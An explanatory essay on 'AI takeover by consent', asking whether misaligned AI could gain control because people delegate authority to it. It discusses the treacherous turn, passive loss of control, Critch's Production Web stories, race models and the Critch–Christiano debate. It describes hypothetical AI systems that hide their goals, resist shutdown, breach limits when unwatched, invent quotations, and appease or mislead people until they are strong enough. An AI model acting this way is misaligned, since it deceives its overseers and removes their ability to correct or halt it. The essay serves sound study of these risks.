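# AI takeover by consent: whether misaligned AI could gain control because people hand it authority

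## The claim, and three ways authority can pass to a misaligned AI

AI takeover by consent is the idea that AI systems with bad goals could come to control the future because people gave them that control, one decision at a time, with no need for the systems to trick anyone. For example, a firm lets an AI system choose its suppliers and place its orders, and tells it to keep costs down. Costs fall, and a year later the directors also let it decide whom to hire, because it works faster than the personnel department and competitors already do the same. Later they ask it to draft the firm's strategy, and after a few good quarters they stop changing the drafts. The system never breaks into anything, threatens anyone or misreports what it is doing. But if it pursues only low recorded costs, the firm's main decisions now serve a goal that the owners do not share.

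An AI system is misaligned when its goals, or the effects of its behaviour, conflict with what the people it acts for want. It need not be malicious: the purchasing system only has to aim at a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as recorded costs in place of a healthy business. Delegation means giving an AI system the authority to decide or act without a person approving each step, so the firm delegates purchasing when it stops approving each order. Researchers who compare stories of AI takeover define takeover as a state in which AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. One firm with a bad purchasing system is far from a takeover. The concern is that the same thing could happen in very many firms, ministries and armies at once.

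### The step that the claim removes

In the better-known account of AI takeover, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI system hides its goal before it takes control. Suppose the system has a goal that its makers would reject and can predict how they would react. Nearly any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by researchers from many countries led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives the example that even a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has an incentive to make shutdown difficult, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off. While the system is weak, open resistance would fail, so its best course is to cooperate and pass its tests. Its makers then relax and give it more access, and it stops cooperating when it is strong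 enough to win.

This account is frightening because early good behaviour is poor evidence that a system is safe. A harmless system and a hostile one willing to wait would act alike until the hostile one turned on people.

In a takeover by consent, the AI doesn't need to hide its bad goal. People give it more access even though the goal is visible, or because nobody looked for it. Often there is no treacherous turn either, since a system that already makes the important decisions has little left to seize. In Bostrom's account, people keep handing over authority because they don't know about the bad goal. Takeover by consent needs another explanation for why they would spend years using a technology that is working against them, and the usual candidates are competition, convenience and inattention. Anyone who thinks people generally stop using things that visibly harm them will find this the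 weak point of the idea.

Takeover stories differ mainly in whether AI capabilities jump suddenly or climb over years, whether one system or many end up in charge, and what type of misalignment is involved. Misalignment is usually divided into outer and inner. Outer misalignment means that the training target itself is wrong, like the firm's recorded costs. Inner misalignment means that the system learned a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a small case from a video game. Researchers rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot.

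Consent fits some of these combinations much better than others. If capability jumped over a few days, thousands of boards and ministries would have no time to hand over authority, so the claim fits slow scenarios, and most naturally those with many systems. It also fits outer misalignment better. A system that pursues a rough proxy for what people want will please them for a while without pretending, whereas a system with some unrelated goal would probably have to pretend. Neither the definition of takeover nor the three variables involves deception, so takeovers include both one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI hides its goals and then receives authority, and the outcome of the Production Web, a story about automated companies whose boards stop checking them.

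### Four conditions

For a future to count as takeover by consent, four things have to be true of it:

1. The AI systems have goals that are bad by human standards.
2. The authority that people hand over is large enough to settle the most consequential decisions.
3. People cannot take the authority back.
4. The handover did not require strategic deception by the AI, meaning that the AI did not have to mislead people on purpose in order to reach a goal.

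The condition about goals separates takeover from dependence, in which people hand most decisions to systems that serve them well. Some would regret that dependence, but it would be a different problem.

It is harder to say how much authority is enough. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) separates "power over", the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not do, from "power to", the capacity to do a broad range of things. When one party holds illegitimate power over another, the other loses by definition. But one party can gain "power to" without anyone else losing. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and the patients gain too. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to gather power is that money and technology help with almost any goal, which is a reason to expect them to gain "power to". An argument that people will lose power therefore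 has to show more than that AI systems will become powerful.

Bales describes three forms the loss could take. Domination is subjection to illegitimate power. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a good life, for instance because people can no longer get food or shelter. Disenfranchisement is the loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The definition of takeover comes closest to disenfranchisement, so, oddly, a takeover could leave people comfortable. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of the Earth's resources and living well on them while AI systems run a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Similarly, the owners of the firm may collect larger dividends than before and still have no say in what it does.

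Consent may not be enough to make power legitimate. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players agree to this, the coach does it for their good, and it would be strange to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales mostly stays neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but he thinks it plausibly depends in part on whether the holder could use the power against the interests of those under it. That factor would count against an AI system with bad goals even if everyone had agreed to its appointment. The "consent" in takeover by consent describes how the AI got its authority, and is no reason to be content with the result.

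Bales's paper is mainly about AI systems that actively seize power, and he sets aside the possibility that AI will simply make the world too complex for people to steer. Yet his closing list of the claims that the question depends on includes the claim that humans will voluntarily hand substantial power to goal-driven systems, so even in that scenario a handover comes before the seizure. In his footnotes he also allows that many systems with modest goals might together disenfranchise humanity without any of them aiming to. That possibility is close to the mechanism at issue here, but he leaves it for another paper. He regards the existing arguments for radical disempowerment as speculative and the question as unsettled.

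The condition that people cannot take the authority back matters because most delegation is reversible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint on possible routes to catastrophe, point out that handing over authority is not by itself permanent disempowerment. People may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when none of these gives people a realistic way to regain authority.

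The firm could lose the practical ability to take back control while keeping every legal right to do so. Its board can vote to switch the system off at any meeting, so it has nominal control. But the board would lose effective control if the firm had dismissed its buyers, its suppliers dealt only with the system, and rivals would undercut it during the two years it needed to rebuild its purchasing department. No board would ever vote to switch the system off under those conditions.

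Whether cases like this count as loss of control depends on how hard recovery has to be. The 2025 report described AI systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), changed this to regaining control being "either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on responding to such events, bases its whole classification on the difference between the two. For delegation, the "extremely costly" case matters most, because the firm could always go back and the question is whether anyone would accept the cost.

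There is a little evidence that doing without AI gets harder the more people use it. The 2026 edition cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. This is one study of one skill, and it does not rule out that the doctors could have regained the skill with practice.

Deception is not "required" if people would have handed over the same authority without it, so the claim can hold even if an AI system lies along the way. The absence of lies is weak evidence for the claim if people never had the chance to react to the truth. The best evidence is what people did after learning that a system was misbehaving.

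### Open, unexamined and concealed delegation

Authority can pass to a misaligned system in three ways, which differ in what people knew and what the system did to keep them from knowing.

In open delegation, people hand over authority despite available evidence of misalignment. For example, a haulage company audits its AI scheduler and learns that it meets its targets by cutting drivers' rest. The directors want rested drivers, but after reading the audit they still extend the scheduler to the whole fleet because a competitor has just done the same.

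In unexamined delegation, people give an AI authority without checking it, or on ambiguous evidence, while the AI hides nothing. For example, a city might let an AI system allocate its road repair budget and judge the system by the number of complaints. Complaints could fall because the roads are better or because residents have given up complaining, and nobody finds out which, even though the spending records are open to anyone.

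In concealed delegation, people hand over authority because the AI has hidden its goals from them. For example, a bank might test a trading system for six months. The system keeps to the risk limits during the trial because a breach would end it, then makes a "treacherous turn" and ignores them once the bank stops watching.

Takeover by consent concerns both open and unexamined delegation, and each needs different evidence. Open delegation is the bolder claim because it requires a motive strong enough to outweigh what people know. Unexamined delegation requires only that people do not look, and there is experimental evidence that they often don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task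 with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Annotation is very different from setting a firm's strategy, where more people have more reason to check. Evidence that people fail to look also does not show that they would keep delegating after finding a problem.

Some real cases will not fit neatly into one category. If a city that never checked its road system receives a damning audit and keeps the system anyway, unexamined delegation has become open delegation. In other cases, one person has the evidence and another makes the decision. If a vendor knows that its product misbehaves and does not tell the buyer, the vendor, not the AI, has concealed the problem. A buyer who never asked has delegated without examination, and the remedy probably lies in the vendor's duty to disclose.

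### Lying, opacity and error

It is often unclear whether an AI "hid" something, because people can form a false picture of a system without being lied to. In strategic deception, the system misleads people on purpose to reach a goal, as the bank's trading system does. An opaque system makes no false statements, but its decisions are too complex, too fast or too numerous for anyone to follow. A system can also be wrong, as when a purchasing system overestimates a supplier's reliability and misinforms the board, just as an unlucky human buyer would.

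The difficult cases are those in which training made the behaviour misleading, possibly without anyone, including the system, intending it. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a study in which people with limited time rated an AI system's text summaries, and researchers used the ratings to train the system. The summaries became more convincing but also more false, and they often contained invented quotations that the raters took for real. The system need not have planned this, because the raters rewarded whatever looked accurate to someone in a hurry, and training produced more of it. The same report offers the analogy of a dog that is scolded for jumping on the sofa and learns to stay off it only when its owner is at home. Few people would conclude that the dog has a long-term scheme.

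The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deception by its effects, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and makes no assumption about what the system experiences. The summariser deceives by this definition, but not by the narrower definition of strategic deception. The claim that no strategic deception is required is therefore easier to satisfy than it sounds, because it still allows deception in the broader sense. A critic could fairly object that people who rely on invented quotations have given little meaningful consent.

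The objection has merit, and a reasonable test is whether a feasible check would have exposed the problem. A reader with time and the source text could have caught the invented quotations, so someone who trusts the summariser without checking has delegated without examination. When training has produced behaviour that no feasible check would expose, people are in much the same position as victims of a lie, and calling this consent would stretch the word too far.

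### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, makes a similar division between active and passive loss of control, where control means the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine this ability, for example by obscuring what they are doing or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems whose choices are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they trust the systems so strongly that they stop overseeing them. The report takes the passive kind seriously because of research on automation bias and because competitive pressure can lead companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose.

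Passive loss of control is a broader category than takeover by consent, because it can also happen with systems whose goals are fine. When a system hides its goals to win trust, people seem to be giving up control passively, but the system is actively undermining their control. An observer could not distinguish this from unexamined delegation without a way to discover the system's hidden goals.

After distinguishing active from passive scenarios, the 2025 report devotes the rest of its chapter to the active kind. It notes that passive scenarios have received particularly limited study and that the field has no standard terminology.

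The February 2026 edition keeps the distinction, but only in a footnote. Its chapter on loss of control covers active scenarios and refers readers to a chapter on human autonomy for a partial treatment of the passive ones. The loss of control chapter lists three required factors: capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that provides the opportunity. It judged that AI systems at the time lacked the necessary capabilities, including the ability to evade oversight. That judgement offers little reassurance about takeover by consent, because an AI system that nobody oversees doesn't need to evade oversight. The autonomy chapter makes no equivalent assessment. It suggests that many small losses of individual judgement might add up across economic and political systems until they cross some threshold, but calls this highly speculative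 and says there are no empirical methods yet for detecting or measuring it.

The distinction remains more prominent in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026), which defines loss of control to include both scenarios in which people passively cede control and scenarios in which AI systems actively undermine it in pursuit of their own goals.

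## An automated company whose board stops checking its decisions

Researchers have studied passive loss of control so little that much of the detail comes from stories. One is the Production Web, which the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells in several versions, labeled 1a to 1d, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that many powerful actors exist side by side. Critch wanted to describe how humanity could die out because of AI technology without any single person or machine being the cause.

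### The Production Web

In version 1a, someone publishes an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies use it to build "management assistant" software. The software reads a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can also direct their staff and settle conflicts between employees, and they let it do both. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at all levels, sometimes including the chief executive.

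After that, companies that refuse the software and keep people in charge of decisions fall behind. Critch and Russell (2023) retell the story in *TASRA*, a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, and add some companies that keep their human workers out of idealism. These companies can't match their rivals' prices, and in the end almost every company is either automated or closed. So far nobody has lied to anyone and most people have gained, since goods are cheap and the workers who lost their jobs left with generous payments.

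Automated companies can close deals faster with each other than with a company where a person has to approve the contract, so they begin to trade among themselves. The group includes materials firms, builders, utilities, and manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Eventually this group, which Critch calls the production web, can run without outside input.

Regulators then lose track of the companies. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, which leave auditors very little paper trail. The courts can't help either, because competition law in the story depends on whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting very good deals. Even worried board members can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".

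By the time people agree that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and the factories are well defended. Critch and Russell compare people to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can't survive. In the 2023 version, a shutdown is still possible, but even the best case brings decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine.

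The idea is older than Critch's post. Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), published on his blog Slate Star Codex, describes an imaginary battery company that replaces its inventor, its workers and its chief executive with software and robots, each time because it is profitable. In the end an algorithm owns the company, and its batteries go into trucks that serve other companies of the same kind. In his simplest case, a steel company buys only mining robots and a robot company buys only steel, so the two could trade forever without a human customer. Alexander doubted that such a loop would form except by accident, since companies start out selling to people and people own the shares. He also expected superintelligent AI to arrive too suddenly for an economy to develop around it.

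### Why changing the details leaves the end the same

In version 1b, the software automates engineers first and managers later. In version 1c, some banks automate themselves to handle the faster payments, so the companies never leave the banking system. Governments also do better, demanding regular reports on what the companies spend and how society benefits. But some countries ask for less in order to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose influence. When people ask their governments to shut down the production web, the governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them. Humans go extinct in all three versions.

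Critch calls what the versions have in common a "robust agent-agnostic process". His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because the group keeps going if one person wanders off, and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who walks in front. In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations as a thermostat does. If people still carry out a step slowly, a company that automates it takes business from those that don't.

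If Critch is right, repairing or shutting down one AI system achieves little, because another system would take over its role. Changing one system might even be harder than changing the rules for everyone, just as it can be easier to talk a whole group out of a restaurant than one member. Critch doesn't think all such processes are bad, and he endorses a proposal for companies to compete at supplying good regulation.

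Critch chose the same ending for all three stories, so their agreement can't show that the ending is robust. The support has to come from the claim about competition. Eisenpress (2024), in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, an article for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, treats it as close to certain that companies will have to adopt AI managers or lose to those that do. One reader who admired Critch's post still found this point unconvincing. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, customers may object, and competition is rarely as intense as the stories require. I expect these frictions to slow the process more than reverse it, but a slower process would give governments more time to act.

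### The board that hears the warning

The stories don't describe the moment when a board decides to stop checking the company's decisions. Critch described it in the discussion below his post, where other researchers pressed him on how AI systems that mostly do what their owners want could still lead to disaster.

In his example, a company's automated chief executive holds regular alignment meetings with the board, and the directors' comments on its decisions keep it closer to what they want. But the meetings take time, and the directors come to see them as bureaucracy that makes the company uncompetitive. They increasingly tell the AI to act without holding one. The AI warns them that its decisions will then match their wishes less well, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes that other companies' boards would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange it.

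This is the clearest case of takeover by consent without a lie, because the system itself tells the directors about the problem before they decide. The directors delegate openly, and the AI follows its instructions throughout, including the instruction to go faster. It can do harm just by making a great many trade-offs slightly differently from how the directors would have made them. Critch illustrates the danger by pointing out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. That assumes small errors compound, but in a real company some of them would cancel out. Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, two researchers in the discussion, also objected that such a story works only if the AI is badly misaligned in the ordinary sense.

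The example is invented, and Critch says only that the AI "might" give the warning. Without the warning, the directors would have known that they were checking less but not what they were losing, which is closer to unexamined delegation.

Besides competition, weak incentives can make such meetings less effective. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) analyses people whose job is to catch an AI system's mistakes. If their pay depends only on the accuracy of the final result, the cost of keeping them attentive grows without limit as the AI improves. This is because a checker who does nothing looks nearly as good as a careful one when there is almost nothing to catch. The proof concerns routine tasks and one type of pay, and the paper also looks for payment schemes that avoid the problem. Still, directors are in a similar position, since their meetings catch fewer mistakes as their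 automated chief executive improves.

Keeping the right to overrule may even encourage people to delegate. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, had participants act as firms that set prices in repeated competition. Some could hand pricing to a self-learning algorithm at the start of each game, while others received its recommendations and could override them. Participants delegated more when they could override the algorithm. A board with the formal power to step in might delegate more for the same reason, although a laboratory pricing game is very different from running a company.

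### Where opacity and appeasement come in

The full Production Web is a less clear case of consent than the board's decision. The management software is opaque from the start because developers tuned it to produce good business results, and its actual objectives are encoded in large networks of parameters that nobody can read. The opacity increases when the companies stop using banks. They do this to save time, not to escape the auditors, but the auditors still lose their evidence. After that, it is doubtful whether any feasible check would expose a problem, and so whether people are still consenting to anything.

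Appeasement is harder to classify. The companies supply people with cheap goods while they need human cooperation, and stop when they no longer need it. If they do this simply because people are still their customers, they are not deceiving anyone, just as a shop isn't when it closes an unprofitable branch. If they do it so that people will leave them alone until they are strong enough, the story contains a treacherous turn spread over years. Versions 1a to 1c fit either reading.

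Version 1d is a much faster story about automated trading organisations. They run anonymous news sites, pick articles that make them look good, and give homeowners cars and yachts so that the homeowners won't support regulation. This version is clearly a case of concealed delegation, since people hand over authority partly because the AI systems have misled them.

### A game for two firms

A small game with made-up profits shows why directors would drop alignment meetings even after a warning. Two firms with automated chief executives each decide whether to keep the meetings.

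| | Firm B keeps the meetings | Firm B drops the meetings |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps the meetings** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| **Firm A drops the meetings** | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If A's directors expect B to keep its meetings, they can earn 10 by keeping theirs or 14 by dropping them. If they expect B to drop its meetings, they can earn 4 by keeping theirs or 8 by dropping them. Dropping the meetings earns more in both cases, so A's directors drop them. B's directors reason the same way, and both firms end up with 8 when they could have had 10, though neither board is confused or misinformed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

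The result depends on who bears the harm. Suppose that dropping the meetings also costs a firm 5, because its own AI now makes worse decisions. Dropping them then earns 9 instead of 14 if the rival keeps its meetings, and 3 instead of 8 if the rival doesn't. Keeping them earns 10 and 4 in the same two cases, so both firms keep them. Critch's story therefore works only if the damage from a less aligned AI comes late, goes unnoticed or falls mostly on other people, because directors who expected to lose money next quarter would keep checking.

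The firms could also avoid this outcome if they play the game every year and can see each other's choices. Each could promise to keep its meetings for as long as the other does. A firm that broke the promise would gain 4 once and then lose 2 in every later year, because its rival would drop the meetings too. With these numbers, neither firm gains by breaking the promise if each values next year's profit at least two thirds as much as this year's. But a board's agenda is private, the arrangement is harder to police among fifty firms than between two, and Critch names antitrust law as an obstacle to such bargains.

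Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, find the same trap in a related decision. In their model, firms choose how many workers to replace with AI, and dismissed workers have less to spend on what the firms sell. With *N* equal firms, a firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving but bears only 1/*N* of the lost sales, so every firm automates more than is best for the group, even though all of them foresee the result. With one set of illustrative values and a very large number of firms, they automate twice as much as they should. A voluntary agreement doesn't solve the problem, but taxing each automated task by the amount of the loss it imposes on other firms does. The harm in this model is lost sales, and the AI isn't misaligned. The firms also choose only once, so they can't make promises that depend on what a rival did the year before.

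Some evidence suggests that people respond to rivals in this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired participants who chose in each round between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved them one step forward. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more, but it raised their own risk of a setback at the end, up to a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants often chose the unsafe option even with the 90% ceiling, about as often as with the 60% ceiling. Their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option when their opponent had just done so or when they had fallen behind. These last two findings come from analyses that were not planned in advance, so they need repeating. Participants also bore the risk themselves, which should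 have made them more careful than a board whose mistakes harm others.

### How much safety competitors give up

In the two-firm game, a board either keeps its meetings or drops them, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets safety vary by degree. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by cutting precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

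A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At an *e* of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting precautions.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's victory. In return, it runs a slightly higher risk of disaster in the one race in *n* that it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at

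*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

as long as µ is smaller than *e* × *n*. Otherwise every team takes full precautions. With µ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

The main result is that enmity and, in most cases, having more teams make disaster more likely, while a greater role for skill makes it less likely. Surprisingly, more information can also raise the risk. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the formulas give no risk if nobody knows anyone's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and about 42% if everyone knows everything. When capabilities are public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, which is very few when a rival is close.

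No AI system deceives anyone in this model. The teams know exactly what risk they are taking, and they take it because a rival might otherwise win. Their decision closely resembles the board's, except that the race has a single winner and a disaster is permanent by assumption. Because of that assumption, the model can't be used to study whether people could take authority back.

Each team in the older model also chooses only once, so, as *Racing to Ruin* (2026) notes, the model can't address what rivals can observe or how they coordinate over time. In the 2026 paper's own model, the most advanced firm's technology creates a risk of disaster for all firms. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms can't reliably see whether the others have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition. Knowing whether a rival has stopped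 therefore helps, although in the older model knowing how capable a rival is made matters worse.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can adjust their speed at any time, and finds that when the danger is low, evenly matched firms can't sustain a permanent agreement to hold back. An agreement between automated companies to keep their boards checking decisions would likely have the same problem, because a board that cancels a few meetings adds very little danger in any one year.

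## Alignment failure or coordination failure: the dispute over the automated company

If the Production Web goes wrong because of competition, the remedy is an agreement among boards or governments. If it goes wrong because the companies' AI systems don't serve their owners, the better remedy is to build systems that do. Critch argued about this with several other researchers in 2021, in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. They disagreed about what directors consent to when they stop checking their automated chief executive. Critch thought the directors knowingly accept slightly worse decisions in return for speed. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought the directors have put a system in charge that was never really working for them.

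### Why the shareholders do so badly

Christiano first asked why each company in the story would aim, roughly, to produce as much as possible, since no shareholder wants production for its own sake. A company that served its shareholders would also automate its work, trade with other automated companies and reinvest nearly everything it earned. But it would do this to have more to give them later, and if food ran short they could tell it to spend its money on food. Christiano could find no point in the story at which such a company would stop following their instructions. He also asked why a loyal chief executive wouldn't tell the board where things were heading.

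Critch replied with his example of the board that cancels its alignment meetings. By the time things go wrong, the directors have told the AI to act without them, so nobody has the conversation Christiano had in mind. Critch described this AI as highly but not perfectly aligned, because it follows its instructions and the directors are content with its decisions given the competition they face.

Christiano thought that a system that keeps its board content for now while drifting away from what the board wants is a central example of misalignment, not a borderline one. He thought a company would get much the same result by putting existing machine learning systems in charge without any progress on alignment. An agent who takes your property and won't return it when you ask is not loyal just because daily supervision would have prevented the theft.

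Another participant pointed out that companies already pursue a high share price, which is not the same as the good of their shareholders. A company's goals can therefore diverge from its owners' interests without AI. But today's companies still pay dividends that people can spend on food, whereas in Critch's story the two diverge so far that the owners starve.

In their 2023 version of the story, Critch and Russell replaced the companies' goal of maximising production with a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which the software learned by imitating human business leaders. This goal is more plausible, since ambitious managers often do want their companies to be large and admired. It also partly supports Christiano's argument, because a system that learned from managers to pursue market share has a goal that shareholders may not have.

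### What a small loss of alignment adds up to

Critch suspected that the two of them were using the word "aligned" differently. Christiano seemed to treat alignment as a yes-or-no property, whereas Critch meant an amount, which can be high and still fall short. He thought it unsafe to round a number very close to 1 up to 1, which is the point of his example of 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times:

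0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴

If an AI system preserved 99.99% of what its owners care about with each decision, half would be gone after about 6,900 decisions and practically everything after a million.

This describes a company only if each loss reduces the resources available for the next decision. If the million decisions concern separate matters and each wastes 0.01% of what is at stake in it, the company wastes 0.01% overall. If each decision instead changes the owners' position by 0.01% in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel, and a million of them would typically leave the owners about 10% better or worse off.

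So Critch's argument requires errors that push in the same direction and accumulate. Competition could push them in the same direction, because it favours speed and output in every trade-off. But they would accumulate only if nobody corrected them. If a meeting after every hundred decisions restored what the owners had lost, the amount would never drop below 99% of its starting level.

Critch allowed that treating alignment as a yes-or-no property would make sense if nearly aligned systems tended to correct themselves until they were fully aligned, but he doubted that this would happen except within a narrow range. Christiano was willing to talk about degrees of alignment, but he objected that the misalignment in this story is large, since the AI systems know they could do something much better for their owners and don't care.

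Another participant guessed that the disagreement depends on how hard the meetings are. If one team can check the AI in a couple of days, the AI is only slightly misaligned, as Critch believed. If a check takes a large fraction of the effort spent training the system, the problem looks much more like Christiano's. If this guess is right, Christiano expected checks to become harder as systems grow more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for the market.

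If the checks would have worked, the directors delegated openly. If no check would have revealed the drift, they hardly consented to it.

### How fast a company that serves people falls behind

Critch also argued that, in the long run, organisations whose only plan is to acquire more resources tend to defeat those that pursue other goals, such as people having good relationships with their children. Christiano thought this effect was real but extremely slow. He estimated that if people on average reinvest 99% of what they earn, an owner who reinvests only 95% and spends the rest on living well will lose about half of their share of the economy by the time it has grown 10,000-fold.

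The simplest way to check this is to assume that wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate. While the economy grows 10,000-fold, the owner's wealth then grows by a factor of

10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900

and the share falls by about 31%, not by half. Christiano's figure is closer if people spend a fraction of everything they own, and not only of their income, each time the economy doubles. Growing 10,000-fold takes about 13.3 doublings, and (0.95/0.99) to the power 13.3 is about 0.58, a fall of 42%.

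| Assumption | Growth of the owner's wealth | Owner's share, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| At each doubling, the owner spends 5% of all wealth and others spend 1% | 5,800-fold | 58% |
| Christiano's estimate | 5,000-fold | 50% |
| The owner's company grows half as fast because people must approve its decisions | 100-fold | 1% |

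The exact figure makes little difference to Christiano's argument. In the first three rows, the owner ends up thousands of times richer despite having spent more than everyone else throughout. Critch's story involves farmland and water, whose supply is fixed, so the owner's share of total wealth matters more there than how rich the owner is. Even then, the owner could bid for at least half as much land and water as before. Christiano added that taxes usually move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little, and that war takes property faster still. He thought that if competition ruined people, it would more likely do so through war or insecure property than through some people saving more than others.

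However, all three of these rows assume that every owner earns the same return on a given investment. Critch's boards cancel their meetings to act faster, not to save money on human pleasures, and a slower company may earn less on everything it invests. The last row is an invented case in which approval by people halves a company's growth rate, and its share falls by 99%. So the savings example is good evidence that people can afford to consume, but it provides little evidence about whether they can afford to supervise.

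Christiano replied that a well-aligned system wouldn't need such close supervision. He thought the extra cost of preserving human values would be tiny unless aligning a single system with its owner turned out to be hard. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost or lost performance of an aligned system compared with a less aligned one. Critch expected a second large cost from the difficulty of getting rivals to agree.

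He used an example of two cultures, A and B, to try to show how this could happen. Both want to preserve human values, but a group inside A comes to care more about efficient business, so gradually that neither culture's leaders see a reason to meet. The group builds fully automated companies, A begins to dominate B, and B responds by tolerating a similar group of its own. Christiano asked why the group would win, since people who care about human flourishing can invest just as hard.

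Critch answered that others would find it easiest to gain influence by investing in the group or copying it. He also borrowed an idea from Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, that groups with uniform values cooperate more easily than mixed ones. Christiano wanted a concrete case, so he imagined widget makers in the United States and China and pointed out that an American firm that gave its methods away to Chinese firms would do worse than one that sold them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. That doesn't help his argument much, because a company that served its shareholders well would accept the same deal.

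The example of the two cultures also involves a different kind of takeover. Critch described the group's technology as aligned with its members, and said the group would have a reason to trick everyone else into thinking it wouldn't take over. Authority would then pass first to the people in that group, partly through their deception, and to misaligned AI only if they later lost control as well.

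### Honest advisers

Carl Shulman argued that governments would step in even if every board behaved as Critch described, provided that their own AI systems were honest enough not to lie blatantly about a coming extermination. These systems would tell the leaders of the major powers that conflict or unregulated AI could kill everyone, including those leaders. Shulman noted that these powers regulate companies and invade small countries over much smaller threats, and have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Honest AI advisers would also help officials detect and stop an AI company trying to overthrow their own state.

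Shulman argued that countries could coordinate because few governments would have to agree. He put the combined economies of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, and AI and computing are even more concentrated. So few actors could strike a bargain, and each could give up a lot of efficiency and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. He expected their motive to resemble the fear of nuclear war more than the altruism that ideal climate policy requires. He allowed that agreement might be harder if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could prevent it.

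The dispute is over what people do when they hear the truth, so it bears directly on open delegation. Critch describes company directors who go ahead despite a warning, while Shulman describes leaders of great powers who stop when warned. Both could be right, because most of the harm from one company's cancelled meetings falls on others, whereas a great power's decision can change the outcome and its leaders would die with everyone else. But Shulman's leaders receive a clear forecast of extinction, and an honest adviser might be able to report only a small, disputed risk each year, which is easier to ignore.

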